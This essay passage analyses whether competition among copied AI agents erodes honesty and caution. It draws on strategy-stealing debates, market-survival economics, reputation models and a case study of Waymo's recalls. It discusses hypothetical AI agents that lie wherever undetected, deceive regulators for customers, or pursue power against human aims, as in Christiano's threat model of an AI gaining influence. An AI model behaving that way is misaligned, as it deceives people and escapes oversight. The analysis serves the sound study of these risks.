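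The Eudaimonians' only handicap during the race is that their probes must carry instructions for what to do afterwards. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion. They would then be a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Random events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact, which partly answers Bostrom's worry about changing values.

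The argument depends on the race for resources having an end. Shulman notes that if unclaimed resources extended forever in every direction, even a handicap of one in a trillion would eventually be decisive. But the universe is expanding, so most galaxies are out of reach and the race must stop. A market has no such end. An altruist does no good while reinvesting everything, and falls behind those who don't give once the giving starts. Giving away a fortune late may still do a great deal of good, but Shulman's argument doesn't show that altruists could give steadily and keep their share.

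*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, named the general idea. The assumption is that a group of people could do anything an AI with unwanted aims and similar resources could do to gain influence over the distant future. They would gain about as much influence as the AI, and could decide later how to use it. If people began with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should then expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

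Christiano also discusses how this could fail. If nobody knows how to make an AI pursue human aims, people can't use AI as effectively as an AI can act for itself. Human values may drift over time. An AI can threaten to kill people, who may be unable to threaten it in the same way. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano adds that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong aims because doing so seemed wise at the time.

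He also concedes that people may care less about the distant future than an AI does, but he expects this to give the AI only a one-time advantage. He is right if people divide their wealth once, spend one part on themselves and invest all the rest. But if they spend a little more than the AI does every year, they keep falling further behind.

Strategy stealing protects aims much better than it protects constraints. The honest sales agent can't copy the bluffer's strategy, because that strategy is to lie. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, lists this as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail: some agents may be willing to lie, cheat and steal while good agents aren't. He distinguishes two disadvantages of having good values. One is the difficulty of getting an AI to adopt them, which technical research might remove.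 The other comes from the content of the values, so even a perfectly honest agent would lose every sale that required a lie.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and whatever those values protect. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children benefit. Similarly, an operator who cares about charity could run the most profitable agent available and donate the proceeds. Aims can stay with the operator in this way, but honesty towards suppliers can't, because the agent talks to them.

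He also distinguishes competitors who have a reason to negotiate from those who don't. In an arms race, both sides would be better off with fewer weapons, so both have a reason to negotiate. Bluffing could be similar, since firms might prefer a rule against it once wholesalers ignore every quote. But a Locust that values growth for its own sake has no reason to agree. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. The closest business equivalent is a firm that puts every dollar into growth and never intends to pay out profits.

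Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would require limits on some kinds of competition, despite the dangers of giving anyone enough control to impose them. He doesn't think competitors fall into a single ranking, though, because the winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A member of his audience pointed out that some failures of the assumption could favour good values. For example, an agent that others trust has options that a known liar can't copy.

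Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), is more hopeful about competition itself. He argues that human values evolved through the same harsh competition that produced the complexity of life, and are not arbitrary. This is good evidence that competition can produce values people approve of, but weaker evidence that competition would preserve them among AI agents, because no human ancestor had to compete with an otherwise exact copy of itself that lacked one scruple.

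### Who survives in a market of investors

Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the best forecasters may not be the ones who prosper. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately do best.

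Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to traders who differ in patience. They proved that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in complete markets, where traders can bet on, or insure against, every possible event. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a benefit next period counts 95 per cent as much as the same benefit now.

A companion paper, *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), combines the two in a survival index for the simple case where each period's events are independent of the last:

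$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is trader $i$'s discount factor, $\rho_s$ is the true probability of event $s$, and $\rho^i_s$ is the probability that trader $i$ gives it. The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, which is zero if they are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero. Attitude to risk doesn't appear in the index, so it doesn't affect which traders vanish, though it can change how fast they do.

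Suppose two traders have correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Such a trader spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of their wealth each period and invests the rest. With a discount factor of 0.95 the trader spends 5 per cent, and with 0.94 the trader spends 6 per cent. The bigger spender's wealth relative to the other's shrinks by a factor of 0.94/0.95 each period, so it halves in

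$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(0.95/0.94)} \approx 66$$

periods. If they start out equally rich, the bigger spender has a third of their combined wealth after 66 periods and about a thousandth after 655.

What the traders spend the money on makes no difference. An altruist who invests 95 per cent keeps up with a miser who invests the same share, as Shulman's argument would suggest, but falls behind by giving away an extra one per cent every period, as Bostrom feared.

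Bad forecasts can reduce a trader's wealth more than generosity does. If the more patient trader believes that a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the relative entropy lowers its index by 0.020, while the generous trader's extra spending lowers its index by only 0.011. The index is then about −0.072 for the patient trader and −0.062 for the generous one, who eventually holds nearly all the wealth. But a fork of the generous trader that made the same forecasts and gave less would beat them both.

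### Where AI agents do not fit the model

The discount factor in the model belongs to a trader who owns wealth and decides how much to invest. A present-day agent's operator makes that decision, so the agent's own generosity or patience has little effect on how fast its lineage grows unless it influences what the operator does with the money.

Operators may not be patient investors either. In an earlier model by Blume and Easley, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, and only those that maximize profit survive. But their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a contrary result by Dutta and Radner that when profits are uncertain, firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever. Paying dividends, like giving to charity, leaves a firm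 with less money to cover a bad year.

The model also has a fixed number of traders who live forever. Blume and Easley call their models "distinctly not biological", because nothing in them corresponds to genetic inheritance. But AI agents can multiply, and their operators can change their values or shut them down at any time. A trader with the highest survival index could therefore lose to a fork created later.

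Massari finds that in economies with very many traders, attitude to risk does affect whether a group survives, unless the economy consists of a few groups of identical traders. Massari considers this exception unrealistic for financial markets, but it is a fair description of a market with a few lineages of exact copies. It becomes less accurate as the copies store different notes and form different beliefs, and willingness to take risks could then start to affect survival.

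Real markets are incomplete. An operator can't insure against every future law that might ban its agents, or every change a developer might make to the underlying model. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, attitude to risk can affect who survives, and the market may no longer favour accurate beliefs. Their proofs also assume that total resources stay below some limit, and the results may fail if resources grow too quickly, as they could in an economy where AI agents rapidly expand production.

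Even when markets are complete, whether they weed out poor forecasters depends on how traders weigh risk and delay. The survival index assumes that traders add up their satisfaction from each period, discounted for delay. Borovička studies "recursive" preferences, in which attitudes to risk and delay can vary separately. Under realistic versions of these preferences, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones or even come to dominate the economy.

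For honesty, the most important assumption is that every trader pays their debts and nobody can steal or deceive. Since traders in the model can't lie, the index can't measure the cost of refusing to lie, though it can measure the cost of giving money away, which is a choice about spending.

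## When honesty pays and when it does not

A seller's honesty matters most when the buyer can't easily check what the seller says. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that such a market can collapse. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so all cars sell at one price. At $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth only $450 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

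Akerlof concluded that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". The harm from lying therefore includes the trades that never happen, as well as what the victims lose. Liars miss out on those trades too, but no single liar gains by stopping, because the benefit of one more honest seller is spread over everyone in the market.

Wholesalers could also learn to ignore rival quotes. An honest sales agent who has a better offer would then gain nothing by mentioning it.

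Akerlof also listed the usual remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a licence certifies some minimum of skill, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not coming back. AI might add another by making quality easier to check. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect buyers' agents to read every review and cross-check sources for discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. But they expect AI-written listings and reviews to become more alike, which would make some of that evidence less useful.

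### What a good name is worth

Suppose buyers pay a trusted seller 2 more per period than they would pay a stranger. One lie would bring in an extra 10 immediately, but buyers would find out and never trust the seller again. If the seller's discount factor is 0.9, the premium it would lose is worth

$$2 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 2 \times \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 18$$

Honesty pays because 18 is more than 10. It stops paying if the seller is less patient (a discount factor below about 0.83) or if buyers discover fewer than 56 per cent of lies (10/18).

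Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed when repeat sales alone can keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that all buyers hear about any cheating by the next period. Even with such well-informed buyers, a firm will cheat if its price only covers its costs, because it has no future profit to lose. To keep the firm honest, buyers have to pay more than the competitive price, and Klein and Leffler compare the difference to protection money.

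Klein and Leffler argue that new firms can't eliminate the premium by undercutting that price, because informed buyers treat a low price as a sign that the seller plans to cheat. New firms instead compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo or an expensive sign, and this spending works like collateral. But if buyers of AI services choose the cheapest agent, competition could push prices down to the cost of computing, leaving no agent with a premium to protect.

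The argument also requires that a cheating firm can't suddenly expand its output. Klein and Leffler show that at an interest rate of 5 per cent, some premium will keep a firm honest as long as it doesn't add more than 20 times its normal output when it cheats. They thought this condition was easy to meet because most firms' costs rise steeply long before that point. But an operator of AI agents can expand within hours by running more copies.

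Suppose the operator runs $E$ times as many copies as usual in the period when it lies, finds customers for all of them, and pays no more for the extra copies than for the first ones. If $m$ is the premium on normal sales, honesty pays only if

$$\frac{m}{1-0.9} > E\,(m+10), \quad\text{that is,}\quad m > \frac{10E}{10-E}$$

If the operator can't expand its sales, a premium of 1.11 is enough to keep it honest. If it can double them, the premium must be 2.5, which is more than the 2 in the example. At five times normal sales the premium must be 10, and at ten times no premium is high enough. A shortage of customers may keep the required premium lower, since an operator gains less by expanding if it has to cut prices to sell more. An agent that already negotiates with all four wholesalers in its town can't expand by cheating more wholesalers there.

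A known closing date also undermines honesty. In the last period a seller has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and pay no premium, so the seller has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that the premium can still keep sellers honest if nobody knows the date. A reputation that belongs to a particular AI model has a closing date as soon as the developer announces when it will retire the model, whereas the operator's own reputation can outlast any number of models.

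Even when all these conditions hold, repeat sales reward honest conduct rather than an honest disposition. Suppose one deal in twenty leaves no trace a buyer could find. A fork that lies only in those deals keeps its good name and earns an extra 0.5 per period on average, so it will outcompete a version that never lies. Buyers would still get the truth in 95 per cent of deals, but they would be dealing with agents that lie whenever they can do so without being detected.

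### Starting again under a new name

On the internet, a cheat can often return to the same industry under another name, which Klein and Leffler assume can't happen. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

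An operator whose agent has a bad record can fork it, give the fork a new account, and carry on with the same skills. If the fork gets full trust at once and a new account costs 1, a lie brings in 10 for a fee of 1. The operator keeps the premium worth 18 whether or not the agent lies, so the premium no longer affects the decision. Lying is profitable in every period as long as a new account costs less than 10.

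Buyers can also protect themselves by distrusting newcomers. If new accounts earn no premium at first, a seller who restarts loses the premium for that time. In the example, losing it for seven periods costs the seller 9.4 and losing it for eight costs 10.3, so a probation of eight periods is enough to make honesty pay.

Friedman and Resnick proved that there is no much better way. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. In each period a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers take their places. If nobody can change names, players can keep up almost complete cooperation by punishing recent cheats. If new names are free, the best they can do is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players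 cheat them some of the time. The average payoff per period is then about

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

which is 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each period and 0.86 if a quarter do. In a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Honest newcomers therefore pay for the possibility that they are old cheats, and the total cost rises with turnover. Turnover could be very high in a market where operators create forks every day.

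An operator can also use copying to get around probation, by opening fifty accounts today, leaving them until they look established, and using them up one at a time. This works if buyers look only at an account's age. If they count completed sales, each spare account needs its own real customers, and those customers could have been paying the premium to an account that buyers already trust.

A fee is harder to avoid, but a single fee doesn't suit everyone. A fee of 10 won't stop a seller who can gain 50 from a lie, and it will keep out an honest newcomer who expects to earn only 5 in total. Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary would give each person one certificate for each kind of activity, without revealing who holds which. People could still trade without a certificate, but others would assume they were dishonest. For AI agents, the certificates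 would have to go to operators, since one operator can make any number of agents.

### One record for many copies

Copying can also make lies riskier. If buyers know that a hundred agents are copies of one another, a lie by one is evidence about all of them. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) studied how people judge a stranger by the stranger's group. He showed that a group's reputation matters when outsiders have some information about each member's past, but not all of it. If they had complete information, they could ignore the group, and if they had none, its members would have no reason to protect its reputation. Judging one member by another is often unfair to people, because members of a group differ, but it is much safer with exact copies, which have the same dispositions.

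Suppose one operator runs 100 copies, each earning the premium of 2, and buyers stop trusting all of them if they discover a single lie. One lie still brings in 10, but it now puts 1,800 at risk, so honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above 0.6 per cent. If all 100 copies lie once, the operator gains 1,000 but has 100 chances of being caught. Honesty then pays if buyers discover more than 0.8 per cent of lies, because at that rate they are 56 per cent likely to discover at least one.

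| Situation | Chance of discovery per lie above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| A single agent that can't restart | 56% |
| An agent that can restart with full trust for a fee of 1 | None (lying always pays) |
| 100 copies with one operator and one record, where one copy lies | 0.6% |
| The same 100 copies, where every copy lies once | 0.8% |
| 100 copies with one record but 100 different operators | At least 56% |

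The effect of copying on honesty depends mainly on whether buyers can connect a new account with the lineage behind it. If they can, copying makes honesty profitable even where almost every lie goes unnoticed. Otherwise, the operator can restart the whole lineage under another name, so the shared record doesn't protect anyone.

Whether honesty pays also depends on who bears the loss from a lie. When 100 operators each run one copy of the same agent, an operator whose copy lies keeps the whole gain and suffers a hundredth of the damage to their shared reputation. This is Akerlof's problem again, and each operator has even less to lose if it expects the others to ruin that reputation anyway. A developer that earns money from all 100 would want every copy to be honest, but it may not control the operators' prompts. A buyer who knows which model an agent runs on still can't be sure whether it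 will bluff, because one line in the prompt can decide that.

Operators who do own a shared name have a reason to select for honesty themselves. In one version of Tirole's model, customers see only the average quality of a firm's products, but the firm sometimes catches and fires workers who make bad ones. Workers behave because the firm's good reputation makes their jobs worth keeping. An AI agent may not care about keeping its job, but an operator that drops every fork it catches lying will still end up with more honest agents.

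Tirole also found that the same market can settle into either trust or distrust. Suppose 40 per cent of agents are always honest, 10 per cent always cheat, and the other half are opportunists who do whatever earns them the most. A tenth of the agents are replaced each period, and a buyer has an even chance of learning that an agent has cheated before. If the opportunists are behaving honestly, an agent with no known offences is 94 per cent likely to be honest. If they are cheating, the figure is 55 per cent. A buyer who needs to be 70 per cent sure will trust such agents only in the first case. That trust gives opportunists a reason to keep their records clean, provided that the gain from cheating isn't too large, but without it a clean record earns them nothing, so they cheat.

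In Tirole's model, one bad period can push a market from trust into lasting distrust. Newcomers inherit the suspicion their predecessors earned, so honesty gains them nothing for a long time and they start cheating too. A one-period crackdown may not undo the damage. A firm that can afford it might escape by firing its whole workforce, including the honest workers. An operator can replace all its AI agents overnight at little cost, but it still has to convince buyers that the new ones are different.

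### Competition and misconduct among people

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition causes. Shleifer assumed that business owners value ethical conduct but pay for less of it when they are poorer. If one shoe manufacturer employs children and cuts its prices, its rivals' incomes fall, and so does their willingness to pay for adult workers. Some rivals then employ children too, and others go out of business. He applied similar reasoning to corruption, executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings and commercial activities by universities.

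Shleifer offered these as examples and did not test the argument with new data. He also thought that competition probably improves ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. This argument applies to AI agents only through the people who run them. In Shleifer's example, Nike can afford to respond to protests because its name earns it extra profit. An operator with a comfortable profit can similarly afford an honest agent.

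By contrast, in Dewatripont and Tirole's model (*The Morality of Markets*, 2023), intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of owners who care about the consequences of what they do. But it may lower the standards of unusually ethical suppliers and of non-profits. If so, a market could keep its ordinary level of honesty while losing its most scrupulous members.

Laboratory experiments have tried to measure the effect directly. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech had some participants choose alone between €10 and saving the life of a laboratory mouse, and 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, knowing that a deal would kill the mouse, and 72 per cent of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the share of sellers willing to do so was 76 per cent.

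Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later challenged Falk and Szech's interpretation. The traders had faced the choice over many rounds, while the people deciding alone had faced it once. When Bartling and his colleagues had people decide alone repeatedly, moral standards fell in much the same way, so repetition could explain the decline that Falk and Szech had attributed to markets.

A much larger project suggests that competition slightly reduces moral behaviour. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues asked research teams to design experiments on the question, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random, and assigned 18,123 people to them. On average, competition reduced moral behaviour by about 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Results varied considerably between designs, so no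 single experiment, including the one with the mice, can settle the question.

All these experiments measure adaptation, that is, whether people behave worse when they compete. None of them replaces participants who behaved well with copies of those who earned more. A small effect in the laboratory therefore suggests that competition does little to worsen people's behavior, but it is weak evidence of what selection would do to a population of agents over a hundred rounds.

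### Inspectors who compete for drivers

Real firms face both pressures at once. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price. Most also repair cars, and a regular customer can bring in over $1,000 a year in gross profit on repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

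Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra rival led stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect rose to 0.09 points once Bennett and colleagues accounted for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood.

Several comparisons suggest cheating, though stations in crowded areas might differ in other ways. Competition did not raise pass rates at stations that test only their own organization's fleet and so have no customers to lose. For cars built before 2001, where a mechanic can more easily hide a fault from the test, each rival added 0.25 points to the pass rate. The effect was about zero for newer cars and for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

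New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and couldn't attract more with low prices, and 40 per cent closed within a year. New stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than old ones. New forks of an AI agent would often be in a similar position, with no record to protect and an operator who will drop them if they don't find customers soon.

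The effect of each rival is small compared with the total amount of cheating, and a station has a reason to please its customers even without a rival nearby. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies estimating that 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should have failed older, more easily manipulated tests passed fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

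### When the buyer wants the lie

In New York, the repeat-sales mechanism worked as Klein and Leffler describe. Emissions-testing stations gave up the short-term gain from repairs that a failed test can bring in order to keep customers for years. But the customers wanted false certificates, and the people who breathed the exhaust were not customers who could take their business elsewhere.

Reputation protects customers because they can stop buying from a seller who deceives them. But when buyer and seller both gain from deceiving a third party, reputation rewards the deception. Neither has a reason to report it, a point Shleifer makes about officials who take bribes to reduce a firm's taxes. Carmakers have faced a similar temptation. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, they missed emissions standards when compliance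 would have cost a lot relative to their margins or annoyed customers who cared about power.

AI agents will do a lot of work in which a customer can gain by deceiving someone else, such as preparing tax returns, writing safety reports for regulators, and applying for loans or insurance. For such tasks, the record that copies share counts against honesty. If one copy of a tax agent gets a false deduction past the authorities, the customer can tell friends, and each of them can hire an exact copy. A version known to refuse false claims would lose those customers in every market where it works.

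Better information for buyers makes this worse, because it helps them find the agent that will lie for them. Only a penalty from outside the sale can change the result. New York's regulators carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010. These audits, together with complaints, led them to revoke the licences of 66 stations and suspend those of 109 others. If lying for customers brings an agent's operator an extra 2 per period, and the authorities have a 1 per cent chance of catching it in any period, honesty pays only if the penalty is more than 200.

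## When caution pays and when it does not

A cautious agent spends money on checks, or turns down profitable work, to make a loss less likely. Selection can favour caution when the loss would fall on the agent's own operator, even if no law requires it and no loyal customers reward it, because reckless operators shrink when they take losses. If the loss would fall on someone else, caution lowers the operator's profit unless somebody makes the operator pay for the harm.

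### When all copies fail together

Suppose a bold agent has a cautious fork. In each period, the bold agent has a 90 per cent chance of doubling its number of running copies and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves only 5 per cent of them running. The cautious agent's copies increase by half every period.

On average, bold copies multiply by 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.805 per period, compared with 1.5 for cautious copies. This average is a good estimate of actual growth if each copy succeeds or fails independently. Of 1,000 bold copies, about 900 succeed and become 1,800, and about five of the other 100 keep running, for a total of about 1,805. Growth is similar in each later period, so after ten periods the bold lineage is about 367 times its original size and the cautious one about 58 times.

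Now let a disaster hit every copy at once. The 1,000 bold copies become either 2,000 or 50, never 1,805. In a typical run of ten periods, with nine successes and one disaster, they multiply by 2⁹ × 0.05 = 25.6, less than half of the cautious lineage's 58. The long-run growth factor per period is

$$2^{0.9} \times 0.05^{0.1} \approx 1.38$$

This is the geometric mean of the two outcomes. Because it is below 1.5, the cautious lineage eventually takes over. The average stays at 1.805 only because of a few histories in which disasters are rare and the bold lineage becomes enormous.

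The same arithmetic may explain why animals and people dislike some risks more than others. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that in a changing environment evolution favours individuals who are less averse to risks they face separately than to risks that hit everyone together. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, assumed that offspring behave exactly as their parents did, which fits copied agents better than most animals. In one of their examples, action A produces three offspring 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise, and action B produces three exactly when A produces none. Always choosing A produces the most offspring on average. But if everyone faces the same conditions, the first bad period wipes out all the individuals who always choose A, and choosing A at random 60 per cent of the time wins in the long run. If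 each individual's luck is separate, always choosing A wins.

A mixture can also beat both the bold agent and its cautious fork. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, give a formula for the long-run growth of a population in which a fixed share $\alpha$ takes the shared risk in every period. With the numbers above, it becomes

$$(1.5 + 0.5\alpha)^{0.9}\,(1.5 - 1.45\alpha)^{0.1}$$

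This peaks at 1.62, when 63 per cent of the copies act boldly. Total caution would be best only if cautious copies multiplied by at least 1.805 per period, and total boldness would be best only if they multiplied by less than about 0.41. Shared risk therefore preserves some caution under a wide range of conditions, but seldom makes total caution the best policy. A single version could produce the mixture, because language models generate text partly at random, so two copies can act differently in the same situation.

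### Shared faults and short memories

Copies of one agent are more likely to fail together than human workers are, because they all have the same faults. An invoice that tricks one bookkeeping agent will probably trick its copies, and a bad update can reach all of them on the same day. But copies serve different customers, so a shared fault may cause only scattered mistakes for months. They all fail at once when an event that affects every copy, such as a market crash, triggers the fault everywhere, or when customers and regulators stop trusting the whole lineage because of what a few copies did.

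An operator can spread the risk by running agents on several unrelated models, and the gain can be large. In Brennan and Lo's example, a population whose members have separate luck grows 17.6 per cent faster per generation than the best population under shared luck, and after 50 generations it is about 3,325 times as big. But spreading the risk weakens the case for caution, because bold agents do best when their luck is separate.

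These results describe the long run, but operators usually choose much sooner. The bold agent has a 53 per cent chance of getting through six periods without a disaster. If it does, it will have 5.6 times as many copies as a cautious fork that started with the same number. Even after 100 periods, the bold lineage is ahead in about a fifth of cases, and it takes about 1,000 periods for that chance to fall below 1 per cent. If a period is a month and operators change models every six months, an operator who moves the more successful prompt to the new model will move the bold one more often than not.

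The long-run result depends on how common disasters are and how much survives them. The bold lineage would win even in the long run if the chance of disaster were below 7.8 per cent per period instead of 10 per cent, or if investors stepped in after each disaster and kept more than about 11 per cent of the copies running. No run of successes can make up for a disaster that leaves nothing, but software rarely disappears completely. An operator with a saved copy can restart it, though perhaps without the money, customers or permits it had before.

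### When others bear the loss

This arithmetic does not protect bystanders. Legal liability can, but only if the operator can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 treats it as a liability of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Suppose an agent schedules maintenance for lifts, and an extra check costing $500 a year cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The check saves an average of $1,000 a year for a lift operator that can pay the full $100,000. It saves only $300 for an operator with $30,000, so that operator will skip it. The check breaks even for an operator with $50,000.

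Shavell proved that under strict liability, where people must pay for any harm they cause, people whose assets fall below a certain level take no care. Above that level, they take more care the more they own. People with few assets may also take on work they should have avoided. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

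The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where anyone who took proper care owes nothing. If the check counts as proper care, it saves the lift operator the entire expected payment of $600 a year (2 per cent of $30,000), which is more than the $500 the check costs. This works only if the court can find out whether the agent made the check.

Operators with few assets also have little reason to insure. If someone with $30,000 buys cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise have borne. In Shavell's model, anyone who cares only about average profit buys no cover. Those who dislike risk may buy it if they own enough, and they then take the right amount of care as long as the insurer can observe how careful they are. Insurers might find care easier to observe in AI agents than in people, since they could run a copy of an agent through thousands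 of test cases.

Copying can make even a fairly rich operator judgment proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, because copies can all fail at once. Suppose an operator with $1 million serves 100 customers, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of suffering $100,000 of harm. If the failures are independent, the operator should expect about one a year and can pay for it, so liability costs it about $100,000 a year. If one fault would harm all 100 customers together, the expected harm is still $100,000 a year, but it comes as a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. The operator can pay only $1 million of that, so liability costs it an average of $10,000 a year, and the deterrent is a tenth as strong.

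An operator could also weaken the deterrent on purpose by setting up a separate small company for each copy. Bankruptcy would then close one company at a time, while the same careless version kept working for the others.

### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, runs its driving software in thousands of cars. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's own data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for comparable human drivers. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

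The software has also multiplied quickly. Tangermann reports in *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It’s Almost Comical* that Waymo's cars had covered 96 million miles by June 2025. They drove about 175 million more in the next twelve months, and by November 2026 they were giving over half a million rides a week on surface streets.

Waymo has done less well on freeways, which it excludes from its comparison with human drivers. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars that all had the same software fault (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol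 vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

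After a handful of Waymo's cars malfunctioned, thousands lost access to freeways. Ordinary crashes are still mostly independent, because each car meets different traffic. The cars shared a risk because of how people responded to the fault. Once it had appeared in a few cars, regulators had reason to distrust every car with the same software.

This threat is one reason for Waymo to be cautious, since California can restrict the permit that its whole fleet needs to operate. Waymo also runs all the copies, so all the harm falls on it when one of them damages its reputation. Alphabet can afford to pay for almost any accident, so Waymo is far from judgment proof. Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, which makes a bad record hard to hide. Customers ride in the cars, so they want them to drive safely. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated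 vehicles, told Sataua that driverless cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand.

How much each of these matters is uncertain, because no reckless fork of Waymo's driver competes for the same passengers. Waymo's rapid growth shows that a company can expand with a safe driver, but a company with a less cautious driver might have offered faster trips and grown more quickly. The penalty for failure was also much milder than the disaster in the bold agent's example, since Waymo kept its city business. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the May pause and the changes that followed it.

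Accident records are also a slow way to choose between versions of the software. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. At the past year's average pace, the fleet covers about 44 million miles in three months. Even if every car used a new version that was twice as dangerous as the current one, there would be about a 38 per cent chance of no such crash in its first three months. Reimer notes that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles may be a poor guide to the safety of the version on the road now. Waymo therefore has to judge a new version's safety mainly before release, by other methods.

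Some harms to others don't appear in the injury figures. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of the federal road safety regulator wrote to the industry about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Blocking an ambulance delays the taxi's passenger by a few minutes, but it could do the patient far more harm. Waymo's customers have little reason to punish this kind of carelessness, so the pressure to fix it has to come from regulators, courts or the company itself.

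## Cooperation among copies and with everyone else

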